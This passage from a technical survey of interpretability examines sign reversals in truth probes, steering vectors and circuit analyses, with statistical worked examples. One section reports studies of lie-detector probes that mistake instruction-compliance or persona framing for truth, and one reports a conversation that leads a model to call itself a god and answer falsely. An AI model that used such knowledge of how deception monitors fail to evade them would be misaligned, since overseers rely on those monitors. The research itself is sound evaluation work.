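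Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured the reversal in a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements (t_A) had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where it usually ranked false statements above true ones. The general truth direction (t_G) scored 0.954 on negated statements. The cosine between t_A and the direction fitted to negated statements (t_N) was −0.415, so they were partly opposed. If t_A and t_N were equally long, the polarity-dependent component (t_P) was about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

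Mixing affirmative and negated statements does not help every method. Vicidomini also looked for the direction along which pairs of true and false statements differed most, ignoring which statement in each pair was true. On mixed data, this direction was close to t_P, whose sign depends on negation (a cosine of 0.96), and had little in common with t_G (0.16).

### Different models, different layers

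Whether a truth probe reverses depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. With Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B.

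Bao and colleagues compared four types of probe, including a small neural network, and found that the type made little difference in the more capable models, so they attribute Levinstein and Herrmann's result to the model rather than the probes. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so their totals measure how often the probe got the sign right, not how well it worked.

Poulis and colleagues found the same transition across the layers of a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on each of its 32 layers, using sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested it on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences. On negated sentences, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and became high only in the middle layers.

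The relative strength of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth, and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 0.33, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. If these shares grow with the square of a direction's length, t_P was about twice as long as t_G at layer 7, much as in the worked example. The gap on negated statements would then be expected to pass through zero near layer 12. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, which may be why their probes got the sign right on only four of the six topics.

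Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. A study of a single layer could therefore find complete reversal, no transfer or good transfer, depending on the layer.

Many failures of truth probes are not reversals. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on claims about five cities. It had lost most of its ability to tell true claims from false ones, but it did not label them the wrong way round.

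### Factuality directions that flip during a conversation

Many properties besides negation may change the sign. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether the general truth direction, t_G, might be a mixture of features that changes sign with another property, such as whether the text is in French. Bürger replied that t_G had generalized to new topics, new types of statement and realistic scenarios, but that this possibility remained open.

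Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such a property in the conversation that precedes a question. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with both possible answers attached, and trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers. They summarised its performance as

margin = sum over questions of [φ(factual answer) − φ(non-factual answer)]

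where φ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the false answers higher overall.

Lampinen and colleagues began with a short exchange announcing "opposite day", followed by two examples of wrong answers. The probe's margin on basic science questions turned negative. The model's accuracy on general factual questions also fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe may have been tracking the answer the model treated as appropriate rather than the factual one. They therefore retrained the probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, the same remedy as training on both polarities.

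The new direction still reversed in longer conversations. In one script, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe ranked false answers about chakras above factual ones, but its margin on general questions stayed roughly the same. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%. A conversation about the model's own consciousness also made the probe's margin on related questions negative.

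Further tests suggest that the role the model is playing matters. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the representation flipped as the model took each side. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun caused very little change, though its content was just as false. The reversal was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the 4B version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations, however. Because they read the activations after the answer, they also couldn't tell whether this direction influences what the model says.

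### Probes that track compliance instead of truth

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the properties behind such failures by testing eight probes from earlier work. In one test on Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 and requires the answer in square brackets. The correct answer breaks this rule, "(13)", and the wrong answer follows it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and most scored below 0.2. They had apparently learned to recognise answers that comply with instructions, which in their training data were usually the true ones.

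Another test used 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. It placed true and false answers after the same persona prompt, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the prompt. These are the AUROC scores of three earlier probes and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained:

| Training data of the probe | Persona test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|
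| Affirmative and negated facts | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts under instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Affirmative and negated facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row shows that a probe trained on both polarities can still reverse when another property changes. The same algebra applies with "compliant" in place of "affirmative". The new probe's training data include questions whose truthful answer disobeys the prompt, so the probe can't use compliance as a stand-in for truth, and its perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising. The persona result is better evidence because the probe's training data had no persona prompts.

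The one earlier probe that passed the compliance test came from a single question, "Are you being deceptive?". Its makers had reversed its direction because the reversed version worked better in their own tests. It scored 0.956 on compliance but 0.000 on a test in which the persona privately holds a false belief, so neither sign would have worked on both.

Researchers have probably not found all such properties yet. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed to isolate a particular property, but scored only 0.171 on the persona test.

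### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

A steering vector changes the model's output, so its reversals are more like those of an ablated head. The studies below use a method called contrastive activation addition. Researchers take multiple-choice questions about a trait, such as a preference for small immediate rewards. They append the answer that matches the trait to one copy of each question and the other answer to a second copy, and average the differences in activation:

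v = average of [a(matching answer) − a(other answer)]

They then add λv, where λ sets the steering strength, to the residual stream while the model answers new questions. Steering works as intended on a question if it raises the matching answer's logit relative to the other answer's.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering vectors on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They call an input anti-steerable if the vector pushes the answer the wrong way. In many of the datasets where steering worked poorly, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable. These inputs came from the same datasets as the vectors, so steering can push answers the wrong way even on the kind of prompt used to make the vector.

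The format of the answers explains part of this. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the matching answer was A or B, to keep the vector from favouring a letter. Even so, the model was easier to steer when the matching answer was B on questions about accepting changes to its goals, and when it was A on questions about self-awareness. The format accounted for much of the variation between inputs in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

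Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would make steering more reliable. Using Llama-2-7B-Chat, they built vectors from seven types of prompt for each of 36 datasets. Overall, steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, but only from 29% to 43% across prompt types.

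These shares include every input that moved the wrong way, however slightly. A vector with no systematic effect would push about half of the inputs in each direction, so a share near 50% may mean only that steering failed. A distinct group of inputs that the vector consistently pushes the wrong way would be stronger evidence of a reversal. Tan and colleagues saw signs of this in some datasets, where the inputs formed two clusters and the effect was negative in one.

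Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build a vector pointed in similar directions. In a follow-up thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun measured this agreement as the average cosine between each difference and the steering vector. Across the 36 datasets, those with higher agreement tended to have larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. Steering also tended to work better on datasets where the activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped less along the steering direction. Too little training data was probably not the problem, since 150 pairs of answers gave almost the same vector as 500 in most datasets.

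The algebra for truth probes suggests why agreement matters. Suppose the activation difference is g + p for 70% of inputs and g − p for the other 30%, with g and p at right angles and of lengths 1 and 2. The steering vector is their average, g + 0.4p. If its effect on an input is proportional to its overlap with that input's own difference, the effects are:

- for the 70%, 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.6
- for the 30%, 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6

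The steering vector is the exact average of the training data, yet it pushes 30% of the inputs the wrong way. This is a simplified model, because the direction that separates two answers may not determine which answer the language model gives.

The effect of the same vector can also reverse between contexts. When Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma 3 along one direction with no earlier conversation, the model became more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras. After a conversation about chakras, the same intervention made it more likely to answer "no". The effect did not reverse for questions about consciousness.

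### How an average hides opposite effects

In the worked example, the average effect of steering is 0.7 × 2.6 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = 1.64 per unit of strength. A graph of the average logit difference against λ would be the same straight, rising line if every input had an effect of 1.64, so the graph would not show that the logit difference falls for 30% of the inputs.

Tan and colleagues' score for a whole dataset has the same limitation. They average the logit differences at each of seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and take the slope of the best-fitting line. When every input is tested at the same strengths, this slope equals the average of the slopes for individual inputs. It doesn't show how much those slopes vary, so they also examined inputs one by one.

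*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, gives an example from a dataset about gun rights. The average result rose smoothly as steering became stronger, but the results for a significant fraction of individual inputs fell.

The problem also affects ablation, where an average can make a component that matters for only some of the prompts look important for all of them. The note describes a case from indirect object identification. A feature extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations down into simpler parts) seemed important for the whole task, but it was involved only when the prompt named the giver first.

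The note's author recommends reporting the variance of the effects alongside their mean. Effects can vary widely without changing sign, for example from +0.1 to +3, so the share and size of the negative effects are better evidence of a sign change. To predict which inputs will reverse the effect, researchers need a property that determines the sign (a moderator, in statistical terms), as negation does for truth probes. The author warns that testing one candidate property after another can amount to p-hacking, or searching the data until something looks significant.

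## How much do noise and the analyst's choices explain?

A component's effect can appear to change sign even when the component does the same thing on both datasets. The researcher may have used too few prompts, measured the effect differently the second time, or ablated something other than the intended component. Some of these causes produce a false reversal much more easily than others.

### How much effects vary between prompts

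Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a connection's effect on a single prompt as a random variable, since it depends on which prompt and which corrupted version the researcher happens to draw. They patched the connections in GPT-2 small one at a time on each prompt and compared the spread of each connection's effects with their average:

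coefficient of variation = standard deviation / |mean|

This was often about 0.5 with exact patching and often above 1 with attribution scores, which are faster, gradient-based estimates. The faster methods therefore add noise of their own.

This much variation matters much less for averages than for single prompts. If effects are roughly normally distributed, a coefficient of variation of 0.5 means that about 2% of prompts have the opposite sign from the average, and a coefficient of 1 means that about 16% do. The standard error of an average over 100 prompts is a tenth of the standard deviation, which is 5% or 10% of the average in these two cases, so chance would practically never flip the average's sign.

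Connections are at risk of changing sign when their average effect is close to zero. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed attribution scores on ten samples of prompts from the same task. Scores were positive in some samples and negative in others for 9.1% of the connections in GPT-2 on IOI, and for 6.5% in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. They left out only connections with an average score below one millionth, so many of the unstable connections may have had tiny scores.

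To filter out such connections, they resampled the prompts ten times and computed an interval for each score:

mean ± 1.96 × σ / √10

where σ is the standard deviation across the ten resamples. This interval is too narrow. The spread across resamples already estimates the standard error of the score, and dividing it by √10 makes it about three times too small. Without the division, the filter would remove more connections with uncertain signs.

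### Why circuits are less stable than effects

Selecting a circuit turns small differences in scores into large differences in structure, because each connection is either kept or dropped. If the cutoff is 0.010, a connection that scores 0.011 on one sample and 0.009 on the next will appear in only the first circuit.

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of sampling noise by bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets from the original prompts with replacement. They extracted a circuit from each of 100 such datasets and compared every pair of circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Across models and tasks, the average was 0.56. When they paraphrased the prompts instead, it was 0.80. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise.

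That comparison may be unreliable. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 16% for the circuits from paraphrased prompts. Resampling alone is unlikely to make circuits that much worse, so the two conditions may have differed in other ways.

A difference of one connection also lowers the index more when circuits are small. In the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the IOI circuits had 3 to 12 connections. Two circuits of six connections that share five of them have an index of 5/7, or 0.71, which is below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

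Better estimates reduce some of this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) modifies EAP-IG, which multiplies a connection's total change in activation by an average gradient. The modified version follows the activation from the corrupted to the clean input in small steps and multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped about as much as before, and often more, so part of the variation between samples came from the estimator, not the model. Differences between prompt templates remained.

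### Regression to the mean

Researchers often study a head because it had a large effect on the first dataset. Part of a large measured effect is usually luck, which does not carry over to new prompts. Statisticians call the resulting drop regression to the mean. If the true effects of a model's heads are normally distributed around zero, and so are the measurement errors, then

expected effect on fresh prompts = measured effect × V / (V + s²)

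where V is the variance of true effects across heads and s is the standard error of the measurement. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the standard error is also 0.1. A head with a measured effect of −0.4 then has an expected effect of −0.2. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error, and the expected effect would be −0.32.

Regression to the mean explains shrinking effects much better than reversed ones, because it pulls an effect towards zero but not past it. In the first example, the head's true effect has only about a 0.2% chance of being positive. A second measurement with the same standard error would be positive about 5% of the time, usually with an interval that includes zero.

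Regression to the mean is probably too weak to explain even the shrinkage in Gemma-2b, where the effect of removing head 8.0 on the false capital fell from +0.18 to +0.04. If the standard error was about 0.02 and true effects vary between heads with a standard deviation of 0.05, it would have reduced the effect only to about +0.16.

### Errors of sign and magnitude

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) describes two ways a statistically significant result can mislead. The Type S (sign) error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio, or expected Type M (magnitude) error, is the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect size. Both are high when a study has low power, meaning it is unlikely to reach significance.

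One of their examples is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a daughter as their first child. The standard error was 3.3 points, and earlier research on sex ratios suggested a true difference of well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were a full point, a statistically significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would overstate the difference eightfold on average.

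The same calculation works for an attention head. Suppose that ablating a head changes the logit difference by −0.1 on average, and that the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1:

| Prompts | Standard error | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 6% | 19% | 7.5 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 52% | under 0.01% | 1.4 |
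| 800 | 0.035 | 81% | practically none | 1.1 |

Sign errors disappear quickly as the number of prompts grows. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) likewise found them negligible once power exceeds about 30%. Effect sizes are still exaggerated at prompt counts where sign errors are rare, which is another reason to expect a published effect to shrink when it is retested.

Noise alone will rarely produce significant effects of opposite sign on two datasets for a head chosen in advance. If the head's true effect is the same on both and the samples are equally large, a false reversal is most likely when that effect is zero. Each dataset then has a 2.5% chance of giving a significant positive result and a 2.5% chance of giving a significant negative one, so the probability of a false reversal is 2 × 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.1%.

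Noise is more likely to produce a false reversal when researchers search through many components. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in the graph that circuit researchers commonly use. If no component had any effect, searching all these connections would still turn up about 40 false reversals, compared with an average of 0.2 when searching the model's 144 heads.

A later critique, *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, argues that these two measures do little to help researchers design or interpret studies. It recommends testing whether an effect exceeds a chosen minimum instead of whether it differs from zero. A minimum makes sense for reversals too, because with enough prompts a change from −1.0 to +0.001 can be statistically significant even if the effect has only disappeared.

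### One circuit, many scores

Two researchers can also get different results by measuring the same thing differently. Miller and colleagues showed this with the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% for faithfulness in the original study. The score rose substantially when they ablated connections instead of whole heads. It fell when they took replacement activations from a single other prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated components at every position in the text instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

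A circuit's score even depends on whether the analyst averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.5 and 0.6. Both average 2.05, so the ratio of the averages is 100%. But the ratios for the two prompts are 88% and 600%, which average 344%. The original study averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they computed a ratio for each prompt and then averaged.

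Wu and colleagues found that small denominators like the 0.1 in this example cause most of the extreme scores for single prompts. In GPT-2 small, the worst scores came from prompts on which the full model's behaviour was weak. The unscaled gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. When the model performs better on one dataset than another, a comparison of the two should therefore use unscaled differences alongside ratios.

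In other cases, the methods produce different circuits because they test different things, and each circuit is correct for the ablation that defines it. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. In one of them, a connection carries only information about each token's position. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing the activation with one from another prompt preserves it, so the connection can be left out.

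The circuit also depends on the cutoff for including connections. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned the same graph of influences with nine combinations of thresholds. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B, although Parekh chose the combinations to prune different parts of the graph. In a separate test with three combinations, the components that remained in all three circuits seemed to matter most. Copying their activations from another prompt shifted the output towards that prompt's answer by 19.4 logits on average, compared with 1.6 for other components with similar estimated influence.

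### 15,840 analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied many such choices at once. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would submit the same description of that logic.

Mahale searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, varying the discovery method, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold for circuit size, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. All the options came from published implementations, and Mahale preregistered the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven discovery methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold, leaving 7,561 circuits.

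A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement. The main version records whether the circuit lies mostly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen analyses give different statements:

F = 1 − [sum over statements of n(n − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

where n is the number of analyses that gave a particular statement and N is the total. If six of ten analyses say "early" and four say "late", F = 1 − (30 + 12)/90 = 53%.

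The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, that the circuit is distributed and lies mostly in early layers, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, that it is sparse and lies mostly in late layers, came from 28.5%. Mahale proposes that a statement is "filable" (fit to submit to a regulator) only if the share of analyses that agree on it is at least 1 minus a chosen tolerance. Even a tolerance of 20% requires 80% agreement, about twice the share for the most common statement.

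Mahale then calculated how much disagreement would remain if all analysts made the same choice in one respect:

| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Size of the resulting circuit | 27.5% |

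Agreeing on a metric reduces the disagreement more than agreeing on any other single choice, but most of it remains. Circuit size makes a much bigger difference, but analysts do not choose it directly. It depends on the threshold, the metric and the scores.

Circuit size also explains much of the disagreement over whether circuits lie in early or late layers. According to Mahale's counts, 84% of the distributed circuits lie mostly in early layers and 74% of the sparse ones lie mostly in late layers, so analysts who disagree about location have often found circuits of very different sizes. When size is held fixed, analyses still name different layers 27% of the time.

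The overlap between circuits needs the same caution. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections, but the circuits ranged in size from 10 to 10,000 connections. Even if a circuit of 10 connections lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%.

### Why random circuits looked more stable

Mahale also drew random circuits of the same sizes and used the same program to turn them into statements. The random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, compared with 73.2% for the discovered circuits, so the discovered circuits seemed less stable.

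The comparison reverses among circuits of equal size, where the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. The pooled figure was misleading because a random draw of 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP layer in the model, so all random circuits that large yield the same statement. The discovered circuits do carry information about the model, though not enough for analysts to agree on a description.

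The flip rate hardly changed with the wording of the prompts or with the random seed, which selects the prompts. But Mahale tested only one model on one task, IOI, with two variants of the prompts, so this result does not show that a change of dataset rarely matters. A flip here is also a change in the description of a circuit, not in the sign of a component's effect.

If two papers disagree about a component and also used different metrics or ablations, those choices alone may explain the disagreement. Social scientists call this kind of variation analytical heterogeneity. It can't fully explain the sign changes of heads 9.3 and 13.5 in Gemma-2b, because Li and colleagues ablated them in the same way on both sets of prompts. A different type of ablation might still remove the sign changes.

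### When the code ablates the wrong thing

In each layer of GPT-2 small, each of the 12 attention heads produces 64 numbers. The model joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes the heads together, and adds the result to the residual stream. To ablate one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication, because zeroing 64 numbers afterwards removes a small part of every head's contribution.

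*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* found this mistake in an existing program and compared the naive and corrected versions on a task where the model continues a repeated sequence of words. Across the 144 heads, the naive and corrected effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. In a second model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001. An analyst who used the naive version on one dataset and the corrected version on another would find spurious reversals in many heads.

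The corrected measurements, by contrast, were very stable, even when averaged over only 100 prompts. The study split 200 prompts into two halves and ranked all the heads by their average effect in each half. The rank correlation between the halves was 0.974.

This seems to conflict with the instability of circuits, but the study avoided several sources of noise. It ablated each head directly instead of estimating the effect from gradients, and it ranked all 144 heads, which requires no cutoff, instead of selecting from 32,491 connections. It also helped that the study measured the log-probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the sequences correctly, so it could lose confidence and still answer correctly, which would lower the log-probability but not the accuracy.

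Both halves contained the same kind of prompt, so the correlation of 0.974 shows only that the measurement is reliable. If the same heads had a rank correlation of 0.3 between two different kinds of prompt, noise would be a poor explanation for the lower value.

The difference between two effects is harder to measure than either effect alone. The five heads with the largest effects on copying seemed to matter 0.139 nats (units of natural logarithm) more for copying than for arithmetic, but 7.8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, and 27.4% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The effect on copying itself held up in both runs. A claim that an effect reverses between datasets is also a claim about a difference, so it takes more data to support than a claim that a head matters on one dataset.

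### Checking a reversal

Selecting heads on one set of prompts and testing them on another guards against regression to the mean and chance findings. *ObserverBench* (2026) started with 784 heads, ablated the 32 most promising on one set of prompts, and kept eight. It selected heads by the lower end of a bootstrap interval, which penalises heads with uncertain effects. On 256 other prompts, the eight heads had a much larger effect than control heads from the same layers.

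The following steps extend this approach to a suspected reversal:

1. Write a test which confirms that the ablation changes only the intended component. Use the same code and the same sign convention on both datasets.
2. Choose a measure that can move in both directions on both datasets, such as the logit difference. Report unscaled effects as well as ratios.
3. Select the component on one set of prompts, then measure its effect on fresh prompts of the same kind and on the new kind. If it already shrinks on the fresh prompts, regression to the mean is the likely cause.
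4. Compute an interval for the effect on each kind of prompt, and widen it to allow for the number of components searched. Both intervals should lie beyond a minimum effect chosen in advance, on opposite sides of zero.
5. Ablate matched control heads on both kinds of prompt. If most of them change sign too, the cause is probably general damage to the model or a different starting point.
6. Repeat the comparison with another type of ablation and another reasonable metric. When comparing circuits, hold their size fixed.

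## Do different prompts use different mechanisms?

Circuits for the same task can still differ between prompt sets after researchers have ruled out noise, inconsistent metrics and faulty code. One possible explanation is that a task label such as "addition" covers several mechanisms, and different prompts use different ones. Another is that the model has several interchangeable ways to produce the same result, and discovery methods happen to find different ones. A sign change in a single head does not by itself support either explanation, because the head's average effect can change sign even when nothing in the model has changed.

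### A reversal with no change in the model

In the earlier example, a head has an effect of +1 on 70% of prompts and −1 on the other 30%, so its average effect is +0.4. On a new dataset with the shares swapped, the average is −0.4. Testing more prompts only makes this reversal look more certain. The standard deviation across prompts is 0.92 in both datasets, so with 400 prompts in each, both averages are almost nine standard errors from zero.

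If researchers know which prompts belong to which type, they can reweight the second dataset to the original 70/30 mix. If only the mix has changed, the average returns to +0.4. If the average doesn't return to +0.4, the effect within at least one type has changed too. When the two types are equally common, the average is zero, and a discovery method that averages scores before selecting components would drop the head, even though it affects the output on every prompt.

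These numbers don't show whether the head takes part in one mechanism or two. A head that suppresses repeated words uses one mechanism, but helps or hurts depending on whether the right answer is a repeated word. In Li and colleagues' account of knowledge-conflict heads, by contrast, a single head recalls facts on some prompts and copies from the context on others.

### The case for several mechanisms

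Rai and colleagues looked for several mechanisms within each of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "the medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must say what one box contains. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the number of people or boxes, the syntax, or the kind of label. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the top 5% of connections. They studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only Llama was accurate enough to include on all four tasks.

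They then swapped circuits between variants that differ in one respect. When a circuit from variant i runs on prompts from variant j, its loss is

loss = f(circuit from j, on j) − f(circuit from i, on j)

where f is faithfulness. A transfer fails if the loss exceeds a noise floor, which they estimated by resampling the 200 test prompts of each variant. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one, and 7 in neither.

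The position of the answer made a large difference. With eight boxes in the list, Qwen's circuit for questions about the eighth box had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but the circuit for the first box scored only 0.27 on them. The eighth-box circuit did work on questions about the first box. The paper gives two scores for the first-box circuit on its own questions, 0.93 in the main text and 0.80 in the full table.

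The overlap between circuits fell steadily as their positions in the list grew further apart, from a Jaccard index of 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. Chance would not produce such an orderly decline. The pattern looks more like a changing mix of components than a switch from one mechanism to another. That would fit work by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), cited by Rai and colleagues, in which three interacting mechanisms carry out entity binding.

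Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as their strongest evidence. In three of the seven pairs, one from each model, the IOI prompts replace names with labels such as "Person X". Another three involve the eighth position in entity binding. But some failures are narrow. On questions about the fourth box, Qwen's eighth-box circuit scored 0.92. That was 5.9 percentage points below the fourth-box circuit, a gap just above the noise floor of 5.3.

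The noise floor also allows for the choice of test prompts but not for the choice of the 600 prompts that produced each circuit, which is an important source of variation. The IOI results for GPT-2 suggest that it matters how well the method finds each circuit. On four of the six other variants, the circuit from sentences that open with the giver scored higher than the variant's own circuit. On passive sentences, for example, it scored 0.85, while the passive circuit scored 0.52. If every variant had its own mechanism and the method found each one equally well, each variant's own circuit should score highest.

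The overall counts mostly reflect one task, entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs from sequence completion transferred in both directions.

### A faithful circuit can combine two tasks

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit contains a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by searching for one circuit in a dataset that was half addition and half entity binding. These are the results for Llama:

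| Dataset used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit looks faithful to both tasks. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of the single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither.

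Mixing doesn't always have this result. With a cruder attribution method, the circuit from the same mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore claim only that circuit discovery can merge mechanisms without this showing in the faithfulness score.

Their remedy is to group the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Score every connection separately on each prompt.
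2. For each prompt, find the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only which connections are in it.
3. Compress each record to 20 numbers and use a clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar records.
4. Run an ordinary discovery method on each group.

On a GPT-2 dataset of IOI prompts and repeated sequences, the algorithm produced seven groups without seeing the task labels, and no group mixed the two tasks. Separating variants of one task was harder. For four of the seven pairs that had failed in both directions, the method found circuits that clearly covered different variants, and for a fifth it found a weaker pattern. Random grouping produced such a separation for two pairs. For the remaining 129 pairs, the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping.

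Step 2 keeps the size of each score but discards its sign, which is a drawback for studying reversals. A connection with an effect of +1 on one type of prompt and −1 on another would be recorded identically for both. Clustering the signed scores would preserve the difference.

### The case for one mechanism with many circuits

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, changed how common the words in a prompt were while keeping the task the same. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, and has to continue with the target. They counted how often each token occurs in the Pythia models' training text and made four versions of the task, each with words from a different frequency band but the same distribution of word lengths. A fifth version sampled from all four bands. They drew three samples of each version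 for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits were found with ACDC, a method that removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. Circuits from different samples of the same frequency band overlapped hardly more than circuits from different bands, with average Jaccard indices of 0.385 and 0.366. This small difference is little evidence that circuits specialise by frequency, even though in Pythia-1.4B, on average, only 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in the circuits for all five versions.

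The decisive test was what the band-specific connections do. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five circuits and added those that appeared in only one. They compared the resulting gain in accuracy on that circuit's own version of the task with the gain on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other versions / gain on its own version

Efficiency would be near 0 if the added connections helped only their own band, and 1 if they helped every band equally. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.01. Efficiency in the other models ranged from 81% to 96%. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this combination of different structure and equivalent function "phantom specialisation".

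The circuit's own band still had a small advantage, between 0.016 and 0.029. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, which the paper takes as a sign that it came from the ablation method. But zero ablation left the larger models close to chance, so a difference would have been hard to detect in them.

They also copied the residual stream at the last position from one prompt into another, both within and across bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied state at least 94% of the time in both cases. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because the swap worked best in late layers (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M), where the stream may already contain the finished answer.

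A smaller replication used subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are". Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99 for the three bands with matched word lengths.

### Why scoring whole components inflates accuracy

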